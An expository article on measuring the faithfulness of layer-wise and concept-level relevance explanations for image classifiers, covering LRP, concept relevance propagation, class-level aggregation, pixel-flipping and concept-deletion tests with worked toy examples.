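# Measuring the faithfulness of aggregated and concept-level relevance explanations

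## What relevance explanations claim about an image and about a class

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse", "safe" or "laptop computer". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a person can't tell from a network's millions of learned numbers why it classified a given picture as a horse. Relevance methods partly explain such a result by splitting the network's output for that picture into shares and assigning each share to a pixel or to an internal part of the network. Researchers then average or group these shares over many pictures to draw conclusions about a whole class, for instance that a network detects cartons by a watermark. Getting from the shares for one picture to a conclusion about a class takes several steps, and each can go wrong separately.

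### Splitting a class score among units

A network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer below by learned weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The common type of unit also replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Most work on relevance uses convolutional networks, in which units form channels. All units in a channel apply the same weights, each at a different position in the image, so the channel's activations form a small map of where one pattern occurs. The final layer produces a score for each class, also called a logit, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function usually turns these scores into probabilities, but relevance methods for images start from the score before that step, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image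 Classification* (2021) describes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the method on which concept-level relevance builds. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it both for neural networks and for an older family of image classifiers. LRP takes the class score as the relevance of the output and passes it back down, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Write $a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight from $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for what $i$ contributes to $j$, and $z_j$ for the sum of these contributions. Then $i$ receives from $j$ the relevance

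$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j,$$

and the relevance of $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. For every $j$ the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and always equals the class score. This is the conservation property.

For example, a made-up network has three inputs (p, q and r), two hidden units (A and B) and a class score equal to 2A + 0.5B, with no biases. If A's activation is 3 and B's is 4, the score is 8, with 6 from A and 2 from B.

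| Input | Activation | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| q | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| r | 1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Input p supplies two thirds of A's sum and therefore takes two thirds of A's 6. Input r ends up slightly negative, which means that on balance it counts against the class. Setting r to zero does in fact raise the score, from 8 to 8.5. (The exact agreement is a luxury of the toy, in which no unit's sum drops below zero. Real networks are not so obliging.)

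Conservation alone guarantees little. Suppose the backward pass distributed relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The total would still be 8, but r would get +2.7 instead of −0.5, so an input that lowers the score would look like evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample of this kind and warned that a decomposition can satisfy conservation without being unique or meaningful. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet. Researchers use several such rules, including the epsilon rule, which adds a small term to the denominator to keep the division stable, and the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions.

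A relevance score always depends on the rule used to compute it, including how that rule treats biases. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) includes the bias in the denominator and points out that conservation then holds only without bias terms. If A in the toy network had a bias of 1, the score would rise to 10, but the three inputs would still share 8.

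### From pixels to concepts

A heatmap of pixel relevance shows only where the relevant pixels are. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap highlights the area around the head but doesn't show whether the network responded to the colour of the red stripe, its shape, or the eye next to it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a small change to LRP. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) runs the same backward pass, but at a chosen layer it sets relevance to zero outside selected channels and propagates only the rest to the pixels. In the toy network, the inputs receive relevances of 4, 4 and −2 when only A is kept, and 0.5, 0 and 1.5 when only B is kept. These two partial maps add up to the full one.

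To get a single number for a channel $c$ on image $x$, its relevances are summed over all positions $k$:

$$R_c(x) = \sum_k R_{k,c}(x).$$

A channel's concept relevance is the sum of its relevance over all positions in the image. For the woodpecker, it ranked a dotted texture on the torso above the features on the head, which the heatmap would not have suggested. The sum discards position and can hide opposing contributions. For example, a channel with +5 in one corner and −5 in another sums to zero, the same as a channel that played no part.

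A "concept" here is an internal feature that the explanation treats as one item, either a channel or a direction in activation space. People choose names such as "dots" or "red spot" by looking at the images for which the channel was most relevant, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective. A single channel may not correspond to one concept in the everyday sense.

Relevance also differs from activation, though the two are easy to confuse. In the toy network, B is more active than A (4 against 3) but has a third of A's relevance, because the output gives B little weight. If that weight were zero, B would still be active but would have no effect on the output. In a VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all respond to buttons and keys and would seem redundant if grouped by activation. Their relevance differed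 on a picture of a remote control. The two channels for round buttons received positive relevance for the correct class, and the channel for typical keyboard layouts received negative relevance. The fourth, channel 446, was active but received no relevance; it turned out to matter for typewriter keyboards.

The problem gets worse when an image contains several objects. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, note that the most active channels may belong to any of the objects, such as the rider when the question is about the horse. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which studies networks that take DNA sequences as input, makes the same distinction between activation, which characterises what a unit detects, and CRP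 relevance, which also reflects how the rest of the network uses that unit for each class.

### From one image to a class

A concept relevance score is computed for one prediction. To summarize a class, researchers compute these scores for many images of the class, then either average them or group similar explanations. Some methods then keep a typical profile for each group, called a class prototype.

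Averaging heatmaps across images can remove the information it is meant to summarise. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows heatmaps for ships in which the wheelhouse matters in one picture and the sails or the bow in another. The average of these heatmaps highlights the centre of the image, which is accurate but uninformative. Averaging concept relevances avoids this problem, since a channel for sails counts wherever the sails are, but it still mixes different cases. For example, one concept might have relevance 5 in 20 of a class's 100 images and 0 in the rest, while another has relevance 1 in all 100. Both have a mean of 1, though the network treats them quite differently.

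Averaging the absolute values of the scores prevents positive and negative relevances from cancelling, but it no longer distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. The maximum score can come from a single unusual image.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues, keeps different cases apart by computing a heatmap for every image and clustering the heatmaps by similarity. They applied it to a Fisher vector classifier, a type that predates deep learning, and to the horse pictures in a standard photo collection from 2007. The clusters revealed four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a photographer's source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The tag appears in about a fifth of the horse images. Relying on a cue that merely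 accompanies the right answer is known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is a poor substitute for analysing them together, particularly for showing that a network does *not* use some cue. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that explanations can look valid for many samples simply because those samples lack the cue. If a cue occurs in one image in a hundred, a random sample of a hundred images misses it about 37 per cent of the time. Clustering the heatmaps may not reveal the cue either. In the same study, the clustering method SpRAy struggled with complex features and with data in which one group of images was very rare, which is where help is most needed.

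### Three claims that sound alike

Achtibat and colleagues examined a picture of a safe with a watermark across it, and found a set of channels in a VGG-16 that respond to the white strokes of written characters. Results like this one invite three statements:

- The watermark mattered for this picture.
- The watermark matters on average for pictures of safes.
- The network recognises safes by the watermark.

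Only the statement about the single picture follows at all directly from the relevance scores, and even there "mattered" need not mean "was decisive". When Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant watermark channels to zero one after another, they found that these channels had helped the prediction but had not been decisive. They inferred that the network has other, legitimate ways to detect a safe. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the class, and the experiment used only one picture.

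A concept's average relevance depends on both the network and the collection of images. Removing the watermarks from the collection should lower the average relevance of the watermark concept, even though the network's weights stay the same. An average over a sample is also only an estimate of the average over the whole class.

The claim that a network recognises safes by the watermark implies something about how it would classify pictures it may never have been shown, such as safes without watermarks and watermarks without safes. The best evidence from pictures of this kind is for the horse tag. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". But it would still be wrong to say without qualification that the classifier recognises horses by the tag, because four fifths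 of the horse pictures have no tag and the classifier also used other strategies.

Class-level statements about more recent networks need the same care. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) reported that a ResNet50 (another widely used convolutional network) relies on concepts for palm trees, carts and Indian people when it detects an ox. They measured each unit's importance by its highest relevance over the test images. They then generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. When only one of the three was present, the "ox" scores were almost perfectly separable from those of real ox pictures, with an area under the curve above 0.98 (1 means complete separation and 0.5 means none). With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for more than half of the pictures.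 So the background concepts do push the network towards "ox", but none of them is close to being what it recognises an ox by.

### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions whose heatmaps mark punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the heatmaps would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

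People's confidence is not a reliable guide either. Achtibat and colleagues asked participants, 25 per method, whether a black border around a picture had influenced a network's prediction. Participants shown CRP explanations detected the influence 89 per cent of the time when it was present and correctly ruled it out 73 per cent of the time when it was absent. Those shown fine-grained pixel heatmaps from Integrated Gradients performed at about chance level, yet reported the highest confidence of any group.

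Faithfulness is also independent of the model's accuracy. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer shows the bad evidence behind it, so Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring explanations by what human annotators consider the right evidence. High test accuracy reveals little about which evidence a model uses. The Fisher-vector classifier and a neural network both performed very well on horses in the 2007 collection, but removing the source tag barely changed the neural network's decision.

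A simulation in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* shows how easily the question of what predicts the label gets confused with the question of what the network uses. The network used 16 units, but only 8 carried information about the true label. A ranking by mean absolute relevance found about half of the informative units and filled the remaining places with uninformative ones. The ranking therefore failed to identify what predicts the label, but including the uninformative units was correct as a description of the network, because the network does use them.

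Nobody has the correct explanation of a trained network, so faithfulness cannot be measured by comparing an explanation with it. Samek and colleagues observe that to write it down, an expert would already have to understand how the network decides. A last toy example shows a deeper difficulty. Let a score be 8 when two concepts are both present and 0 when either is missing. An equal split gives each concept 4, but deleting either one lowers the score by the full 8. If the function is a single unit with a negative bias, LRP gives each concept 4 when the denominator leaves out the bias and 8 when the denominator includes it. Each concept's share therefore depends on the explanation method, even though the function is fully known.

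Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) suggested that researchers should not claim faithfulness until someone has solved the problem of ground truth. That seems too strict, because an explanation compresses the computation and necessarily loses something, so every method would fail for some input. Jacovi and Goldberg make this argument and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Measuring that degree requires a prediction that can turn out false, and relevance scores provide one. If the scores are right, removing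 the pixels or concepts with the highest relevance should lower the class score faster than removing others, and a deletion curve shows whether it does.

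## Pixel flipping and region perturbation

A deletion curve shows how the score for a class changes as pixels disappear from a picture in a chosen order. To test heatmaps this way, researchers:

1. compute the relevance of every pixel, or every small region, for the class that the network predicted;
2. sort the pixels from highest relevance to lowest;
3. replace the first pixel with something uninformative, run the network again and record the new score for the same class;
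4. replace the next pixel too, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue for a fixed number of steps;
5. repeat this for many images and average the curves.

Damaging a picture almost anywhere tends to lower the score, so researchers compare the average curve with a control curve that they get by removing pixels in random order.

### Flipping the pixels of digits

Bach and colleagues published an early version of this test alongside LRP. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these pictures is black or white, so inverting a pixel is an obvious way to destroy its information. They coded black as 1 and white as −1, and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. Photographs have no equally obvious replacement value, because a grey box may hide a flower but won't hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

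The network classified 99.2 per cent of digits correctly. Bach and colleagues averaged its output over 1,011 threes and 983 fours, and later over all ten digits. The score for the true digit dropped quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and the network eventually predicted a different digit. The score dropped much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero.

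Some of the most relevant pixels were not part of the digit. In a three, the blank space on the left had high relevance because strokes there would make it an eight. Flipping highly relevant blank pixels lowered the score quickly, and flipping the most relevant pixels of a three turned it into an eight. If Bach and colleagues had graded the heatmaps by how well they matched the digit's outline, they would have counted these pixels as mistakes. A deletion test avoids this because it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand where the evidence should be.

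They also tested negative relevance by computing a heatmap for a wrong digit and flipping the pixels that counted most against that digit. At an intermediate share of flipped pixels, the network classified the threes as eights. The fours turned into a noisy blob on top of a line, and their score for "nine" rose only moderately.

### Region perturbation on photographs

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the procedure from single pixels to regions, and from flipping to any kind of replacement. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the selected squares with colours drawn from a uniform distribution. They replaced 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of each image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

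They compared three kinds of heatmap with a random order. The heatmaps came from LRP; sensitivity analysis, which scores a pixel by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly; and deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal back through the network's filters and discards negative evidence. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and from MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. One network classified the ImageNet images, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes.

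LRP produced the steepest drop on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. Sensitivity analysis did worst, and on SUN397 it did worse than removing squares at random. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the SUN397 images being unlike the network's training data, which makes the network's response to tiny changes a poor guide to which regions matter. The advantage over random order was also smaller for scenes than for objects, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere and the order of removal matters less.

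Several of these researchers had introduced LRP, but they argued that the test does not favour it, because the test uses only the ranking of the regions and not LRP's conservation property. That seems right, but the settings still affect the results. The 2017 journal version, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, repeated the comparison with squares 1 to 19 pixels wide. LRP stayed ahead throughout, but deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only with squares of 9 or 19 pixels. The network's filters were 11 pixels wide, and deconvolution heatmaps largely reflect the responses of whole filters, which small squares barely disturb. The choice of replacement can also change the results.

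A steep drop can also mislead. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran pixel flipping on a VGG-16 and a ResNet50, and used inpainting to fill the gaps based on the surrounding image. Integrated Gradients had by far the fastest initial drop, but its curve then flattened. In a picture of a Swiss mountain dog, replacing 10 per cent of the pixels removed most of the score, although the dog looked almost unchanged. Integrated Gradients had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern it used to recognise the dog. The altered picture was in effect an adversarial example, an image with small changes that fool a network but not a person. Some researchers retrain the network after deletion to separate the effect of lost information from the network's reaction to unusual inputs.

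### Two removal orders and two areas

Most-relevant-first order (MoRF) removes regions from the highest relevance down, and least-relevant-first order (LeRF) removes them from the lowest up. LeRF starts with the regions whose relevance is most negative, not those nearest zero, so its curve may rise before it falls. In the toy network of the previous section, p, q and r had relevances of 4.5, 4 and −0.5. Setting them to zero in LeRF order takes the score from 8 to 8.5, 4.5 and then 0, while MoRF order takes it from 8 to 3.5, 1.5 and then 0.

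Samek and colleagues condensed the MoRF curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Write $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements, $f$ for the class score and $L$ for the number of steps. For one image,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}})\right].$$

This is the mean drop from the original score over steps 0 to $L$. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the mean gap between the two orders:

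$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}})\right].$$

Both are then averaged over the images, and higher values are better. Here is a made-up picture with three regions:

| Step | MoRF score | LeRF score | Drop in MoRF order | Gap between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
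| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mean | | | **0.425** (AOPC) | **0.22** (ABPC) |

The AOPC of 0.425 means little without a control. Suppose removing the regions in random order gives average scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean drop is then 0.325, so only 0.1 of the AOPC comes from the heatmap's ordering, and the rest comes from damage to the image regardless of the heatmap. ABPC includes a comparison, because it is the mean drop in MoRF order minus the mean drop in LeRF order.

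AOPC values from different networks are hard to compare because they depend on the network as well as on the heatmap. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC tracked a network's accuracy as the network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Conventions also differ. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) leaves step 0 out of the ABPC average, which would raise the example's 0.22 to 0.29. It also notes that the curves validate an explanation only for the kind of replacement used to make them. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests heatmaps for vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), records the network's accuracy instead of its score in both removal orders. Accuracy changes only when damage changes the network's top answer, so it misses drops in the score that leave the top answer the same.

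### Order and size

AOPC and ABPC test the order of the features, not the size of their relevance scores. Suppose another explanation of the toy network gave p, q and r relevances of 7, 0.6 and 0.4. These also add up to 8 and put the inputs in the same order, so both deletion curves and both areas stay the same. But removing q lowers the network's score by 4, so a relevance of 0.6 is far too low.

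Correlation tests check size. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined faithfulness correlation as follows. Pick many random sets of features, all of the same size. For each set $S$, add up the relevances, set the features to a baseline value and record the drop in the output. Then compute the correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\right).$$

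With sets of one feature and a baseline of zero, the original relevances in the toy network get a perfect 1, since they match the drops of 4.5, 4 and −0.5 exactly. The alternative gets about 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues sampled the sets because there are usually too many to try, and warned that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Sensitivity-n is a stricter condition, requiring the relevances of *any* n features to add up to exactly the change in output when those features are removed. The toy network satisfies it for n = 1 and n = 3 but fails for n = 2. Inputs p and q have a combined relevance of 8.5, but removing both lowers the score by only 6.5, because unit A's sum drops to −1 and the unit outputs zero instead. Few explanations of a real network could meet the condition exactly, so researchers measure the correlation between summed relevance and output change for a range of set sizes.

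A correlation does not depend on overall scale, so doubling every relevance would leave it unchanged. Infidelity, a related measure, penalises errors in scale. It uses the relevances to predict how the output will change under a perturbation, then averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes.

Tests of size and order can prefer opposite explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a function of four features with a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, and an explanation with exactly these values has an infidelity of zero. Removing its top two features lowers the score by 14. But removing the *other* two together, which look almost worthless one at a time, lowers it by 19. A test that deletes two features at once therefore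 prefers an explanation that ranks those two highest, even though its values are far off. (AOPC over the first two steps still favours the exact explanation, by 8.7 to 7, because it also counts the large drop at step one.)

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are mostly not measurement errors. One reader may take a list of relevances as a prediction of how the output will change, and another as a ranking or as a selection of the features that matter. Each of these claims needs a different test. The distinction matters a great deal for class summaries, because averaging relevances across images depends on their sizes.

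### What an average over images grades

The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues describes the curve averaged over a dataset as a global estimate of how faithful an explanation algorithm is. "Global" here means across many images, each of which still has its own heatmap and removal order. Researchers can compute the curve without forming a class summary, so it does not test whether any such summary is faithful.

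A good average curve also doesn't show that the relevances are fit to be averaged. Multiplying every relevance in one image by 100 leaves its deletion curve and faithfulness correlation unchanged, but makes that image dominate the class mean. Conservation partly protects LRP against this by tying the relevances to the class score. The 2017 journal version gives this as a reason why LRP heatmaps can be aggregated meaningfully. It is a good reason, but it follows from the formula and is not tested by region perturbation.

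Samek and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2015. They wrote that wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles on average, but can't explain why a network recognised a bicycle when those parts are hidden. An explanation of that picture might point to the cyclist instead. A method could explain every such picture well and score highly on AOPC, while a summary of the class as "wheels and handlebars" would still be wrong for many of its images.

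The step from tested heatmaps to a claim about a whole class is easy to miss. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) first used region perturbation to show that LRP ordered regions better than chance for a Fisher-vector classifier. They then examined heatmaps for boats, including an average over landscape-format pictures, and concluded that the classifier recognises the water and not the boat. In the average, relevance was concentrated towards the bottom, where the water usually is. The conclusion may well be correct, but the perturbation test supports only the individual heatmaps behind it and did not measure how the "boat" score changes when the water is missing.

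Bhatt and colleagues called it challenging to learn which features a model relies on in general, and left this to future work. To test a summary by deletion, researchers have to take the removal order from the summary itself. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) did this with heatmaps aggregated over many decisions by networks that read EEG recordings of brain activity. The heatmaps made by multiplying each input by its gradient, then normalising and aggregating over the whole dataset, were only marginally more faithful than a random order.

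## Deleting and inserting concepts

A concept deletion test works like pixel flipping, except that researchers remove a picture's concepts instead of its pixels, starting with the concept ranked most relevant. An insertion test starts with every concept removed and restores them in the same order, so the score should rise quickly if the ranking is right.

Concept deletion can separate kinds of evidence that occupy the same pixels. Achtibat and colleagues tested whether a network recognised swimming trunks partly by bare skin. As they progressively switched off the channels that encode skin, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly. Painting over the skin in the photograph would also have hidden the outline of the body, making a drop in confidence harder to interpret.

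### Where to remove a concept

It is obvious where to remove a pixel, but a concept exists in the image, in the activations and in the weights that produce them, and deletion tests differ mainly in where they remove it. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that each concept method they surveyed came with its own faithfulness measure, and that nobody had compared the measures.

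| Place | What researchers do | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Set all the channel's activations to zero | Removes part of any other concept that uses the channel |
| Coefficient in a factorised layer | Write the layer as a sum of concepts, set one concept's coefficient to zero and rebuild the layer | Loses whatever the sum leaves out, even before the first deletion |
| Weights | Set the weights tied to the concept to zero | Changes the network for every image and class |
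| Image region | Paint over, fill in or mask the pixels that show the concept | Removes anything else visible there |

The measured effect of deleting a concept can depend on whether its coefficient or its channel is set to zero. Suppose a layer has two channels. Concept A lies entirely in channel 1, with direction (1, 0), while concept B uses both channels, with direction (0.6, 0.8). An image containing two units of A and one of B has activations of (2.6, 0.8), and the class score is their sum, 3.4. Setting A's coefficient to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8) and lowers the score by 2. Setting channel 1 to zero leaves (0, 0.8) and lowers the score by 2.6, because it also removes part of B. A relevance of 2 for concept A therefore matches the first test but is 0.6 too low for the second.

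Zeroing the weights that lead out of a channel has the same effect on a single image as zeroing the channel, but it changes the network for all images. CDISCO, one of the methods Kumar and Ahuja describe, has a weight test and an image test. In the weight test, researchers zero the parameters associated with a concept and report accuracy. In the image test, they grey out pixels and count the classes that lose more than 80 per cent of their accuracy.

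The size of the change matters as well as where it is made. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) distinguishes adding a tiny amount of a concept to a hidden layer from removing all information about it. Combining these two changes with four ways of measuring the effect on the output gives eight versions of "faithfulness". A small addition measures how sensitive the network is to the concept near the network's current state. Full removal can move the network far from that state, and the two methods can give different results.

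### Concept flipping in channels

Dreyer and colleagues ran a thorough channel test for L-CRP, their 2022 extension of CRP to networks that locate objects. They tested two segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and two detectors, which draw a box around each object. The segmentation networks were a UNet trained on street scenes and a DeepLabV3+ trained on the Pascal VOC photo collection. The detectors were YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, both trained on the larger MS COCO collection.

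In concept flipping, they set the channels to zero for each predicted object, starting with the most relevant. For a detector, they recorded the change in the class score of the predicted box, and for a segmentation network, the mean change in the scores across the predicted mask. In concept insertion, they started with all channels at zero and restored the original activations in the same order. They ran both tests on 100 randomly chosen predictions in about 20 layers per network, measured the area over each flipping curve and under each insertion curve, and averaged over the layers. Each cell below gives the flipping score and then the insertion score, and higher is better for both.

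| Channels ranked by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 4.57 / 4.96 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.85 / 2.46 | 1.20 / 1.65 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
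| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

Comparisons across columns mean little, because the networks' scores differ in scale. The UNet's 4.90, for example, doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful than YOLOv6's, which score 1.34. Within columns, the clearest result is that relevance scores higher than activation. On UNet flipping, the gamma rule scores 4.90 and maximum activation 3.03. Dreyer and colleagues expected this, since strongly active channels may belong to another object in the picture. The one exception is YOLOv6 insertion, where mean activation (1.35) scores higher than the gradient (1.19).

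No relevance method is best in all eight comparisons. The gradient and the epsilon rule are each best in three, and the gamma rule is best in two. The gradient is best on both DeepLabV3+ tests but worst among the relevance methods on both YOLO networks, so a ranking of methods from one network may not hold for another.

The best method also depends on how many channels are missing. Dreyer and colleagues found that the gradient and the epsilon rule often caused the steepest change at first, while the gamma and z⁺ rules often did better once many were gone. Their explanation is that a gradient measures how the network responds to small changes, whereas the gamma and z⁺ rules filter out noise and capture what matters over a wider range.

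A single made-up unit illustrates the difference. It receives contributions of +10 and −9, so its activation is 1, and suppose its relevance is also 1. The three rules divide that relevance as follows:

- The epsilon rule gives the inputs 10 and −9.
- The gamma rule, at a common setting of 0.25, adds a quarter of each positive contribution to that contribution and to the denominator, which gives about 3.6 and −2.6.
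- The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions and gives 1 and 0.

If the positive input shrinks by 1 per cent, the activation falls by 0.1, as a relevance of 10 predicts. If the positive input disappears, the sum becomes −9, the unit outputs zero and the activation falls by only 1, as the z⁺ rule predicts. Early in a deletion curve, most channels are still intact, so most units further up respond roughly as the gradient predicts. Later, many of those units have switched off, so a gradient computed on the intact network poorly predicts the effect of further deletions.

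The area combines both parts of the curve in one number. The gamma rule and the gradient score similarly on UNet flipping, at 4.90 and 4.81, but curves that cross can have similar areas. For someone who wants to know the five most important concepts, the start of the curve is more relevant, and the methods may rank differently there.

The average over layers also hides large differences in scores between layers of the same network. Dreyer and colleagues attributed these differences to shortcut connections that carry information past some layers. If information can bypass a layer, deleting that layer's channels has little effect, however good the ranking is. All the scores also depend on using zero as the baseline value, and using a channel's mean activation instead could change them.

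They also calculated how much each channel's score varied between predictions of the same class. Maximum activation scores varied least on all four networks (0.28 on the UNet, against 0.66 for the gamma rule and 1.12 for the epsilon rule), yet they gave one of the two least faithful rankings in nearly every test. A class average can therefore look stable because the scores don't depend on what the network does with each concept.

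### Coefficients in a factorised layer

A channel is a convenient unit, but a concept may be spread over many channels. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, looked for concepts as directions instead. They took images that a network assigned to one class, cut crops from them and collected the crops' activations at one layer in a matrix $A$. They then approximated it by

$$A \approx U W^{\top},$$

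where neither $U$ nor $W$ has negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seem to be the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

To measure a concept's importance, they multiplied the coefficients in $U$ by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, a quantity from sensitivity analysis:

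$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the output and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all concepts except $i$. The index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. It includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others.

For the deletion test, Fel and colleagues removed the most important concepts from $U$, rebuilt the layer and measured the change in the class score. For insertion, they rebuilt the layer from the most important concepts alone. Over more than 100,000 images, the class score changed more steeply in both tests when concepts were ranked by Sobol index than when they were ranked by TCAV, an older measure based on how the class score changes when the activations move slightly towards a concept. The result also held for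 three other ways of factorising the layer.

The test favors the Sobol index, though. The index measures how the output responds to reducing concept coefficients, and the test reduces the same coefficients to zero. TCAV measures the response to small steps, so it was at a disadvantage for much the same reason as the gradient late in the L-CRP curves. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) argues that a faithfulness metric defined by an algorithm can itself count as an explanation method. In that case, a good score partly means that two methods agree. The comparison is still informative because the later deletions remove several concepts together, and the index could have ranked them badly.

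The same work shows, for a linear model, that pixel flipping assigns importance to suppressors. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. For example, if one feature is the signal plus the lighting and another is the lighting alone, a model can subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. Deleting the lighting feature then damages the prediction. Similarly, a steep drop after deleting "vegetation" would show that the network uses vegetation when it scores chain saws, but not that it treats vegetation as a sign of a chain saw.

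CRAFT's curves also start from the reconstructed layer, not the original one. If part of the class score depends on activations that the factorisation left out, CRAFT doesn't attribute that part to any concept, and deleting concepts can't reveal it.

### Regions of the image

Some researchers remove concepts from the picture itself and rerun the whole network. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which cuts the pictures of a class into segments and groups segments that the network represents similarly. ACE only covers concepts that appear as groups of pixels, so removing regions suits it. In its deletion test, researchers paint a concept's segments grey and record the network's accuracy.

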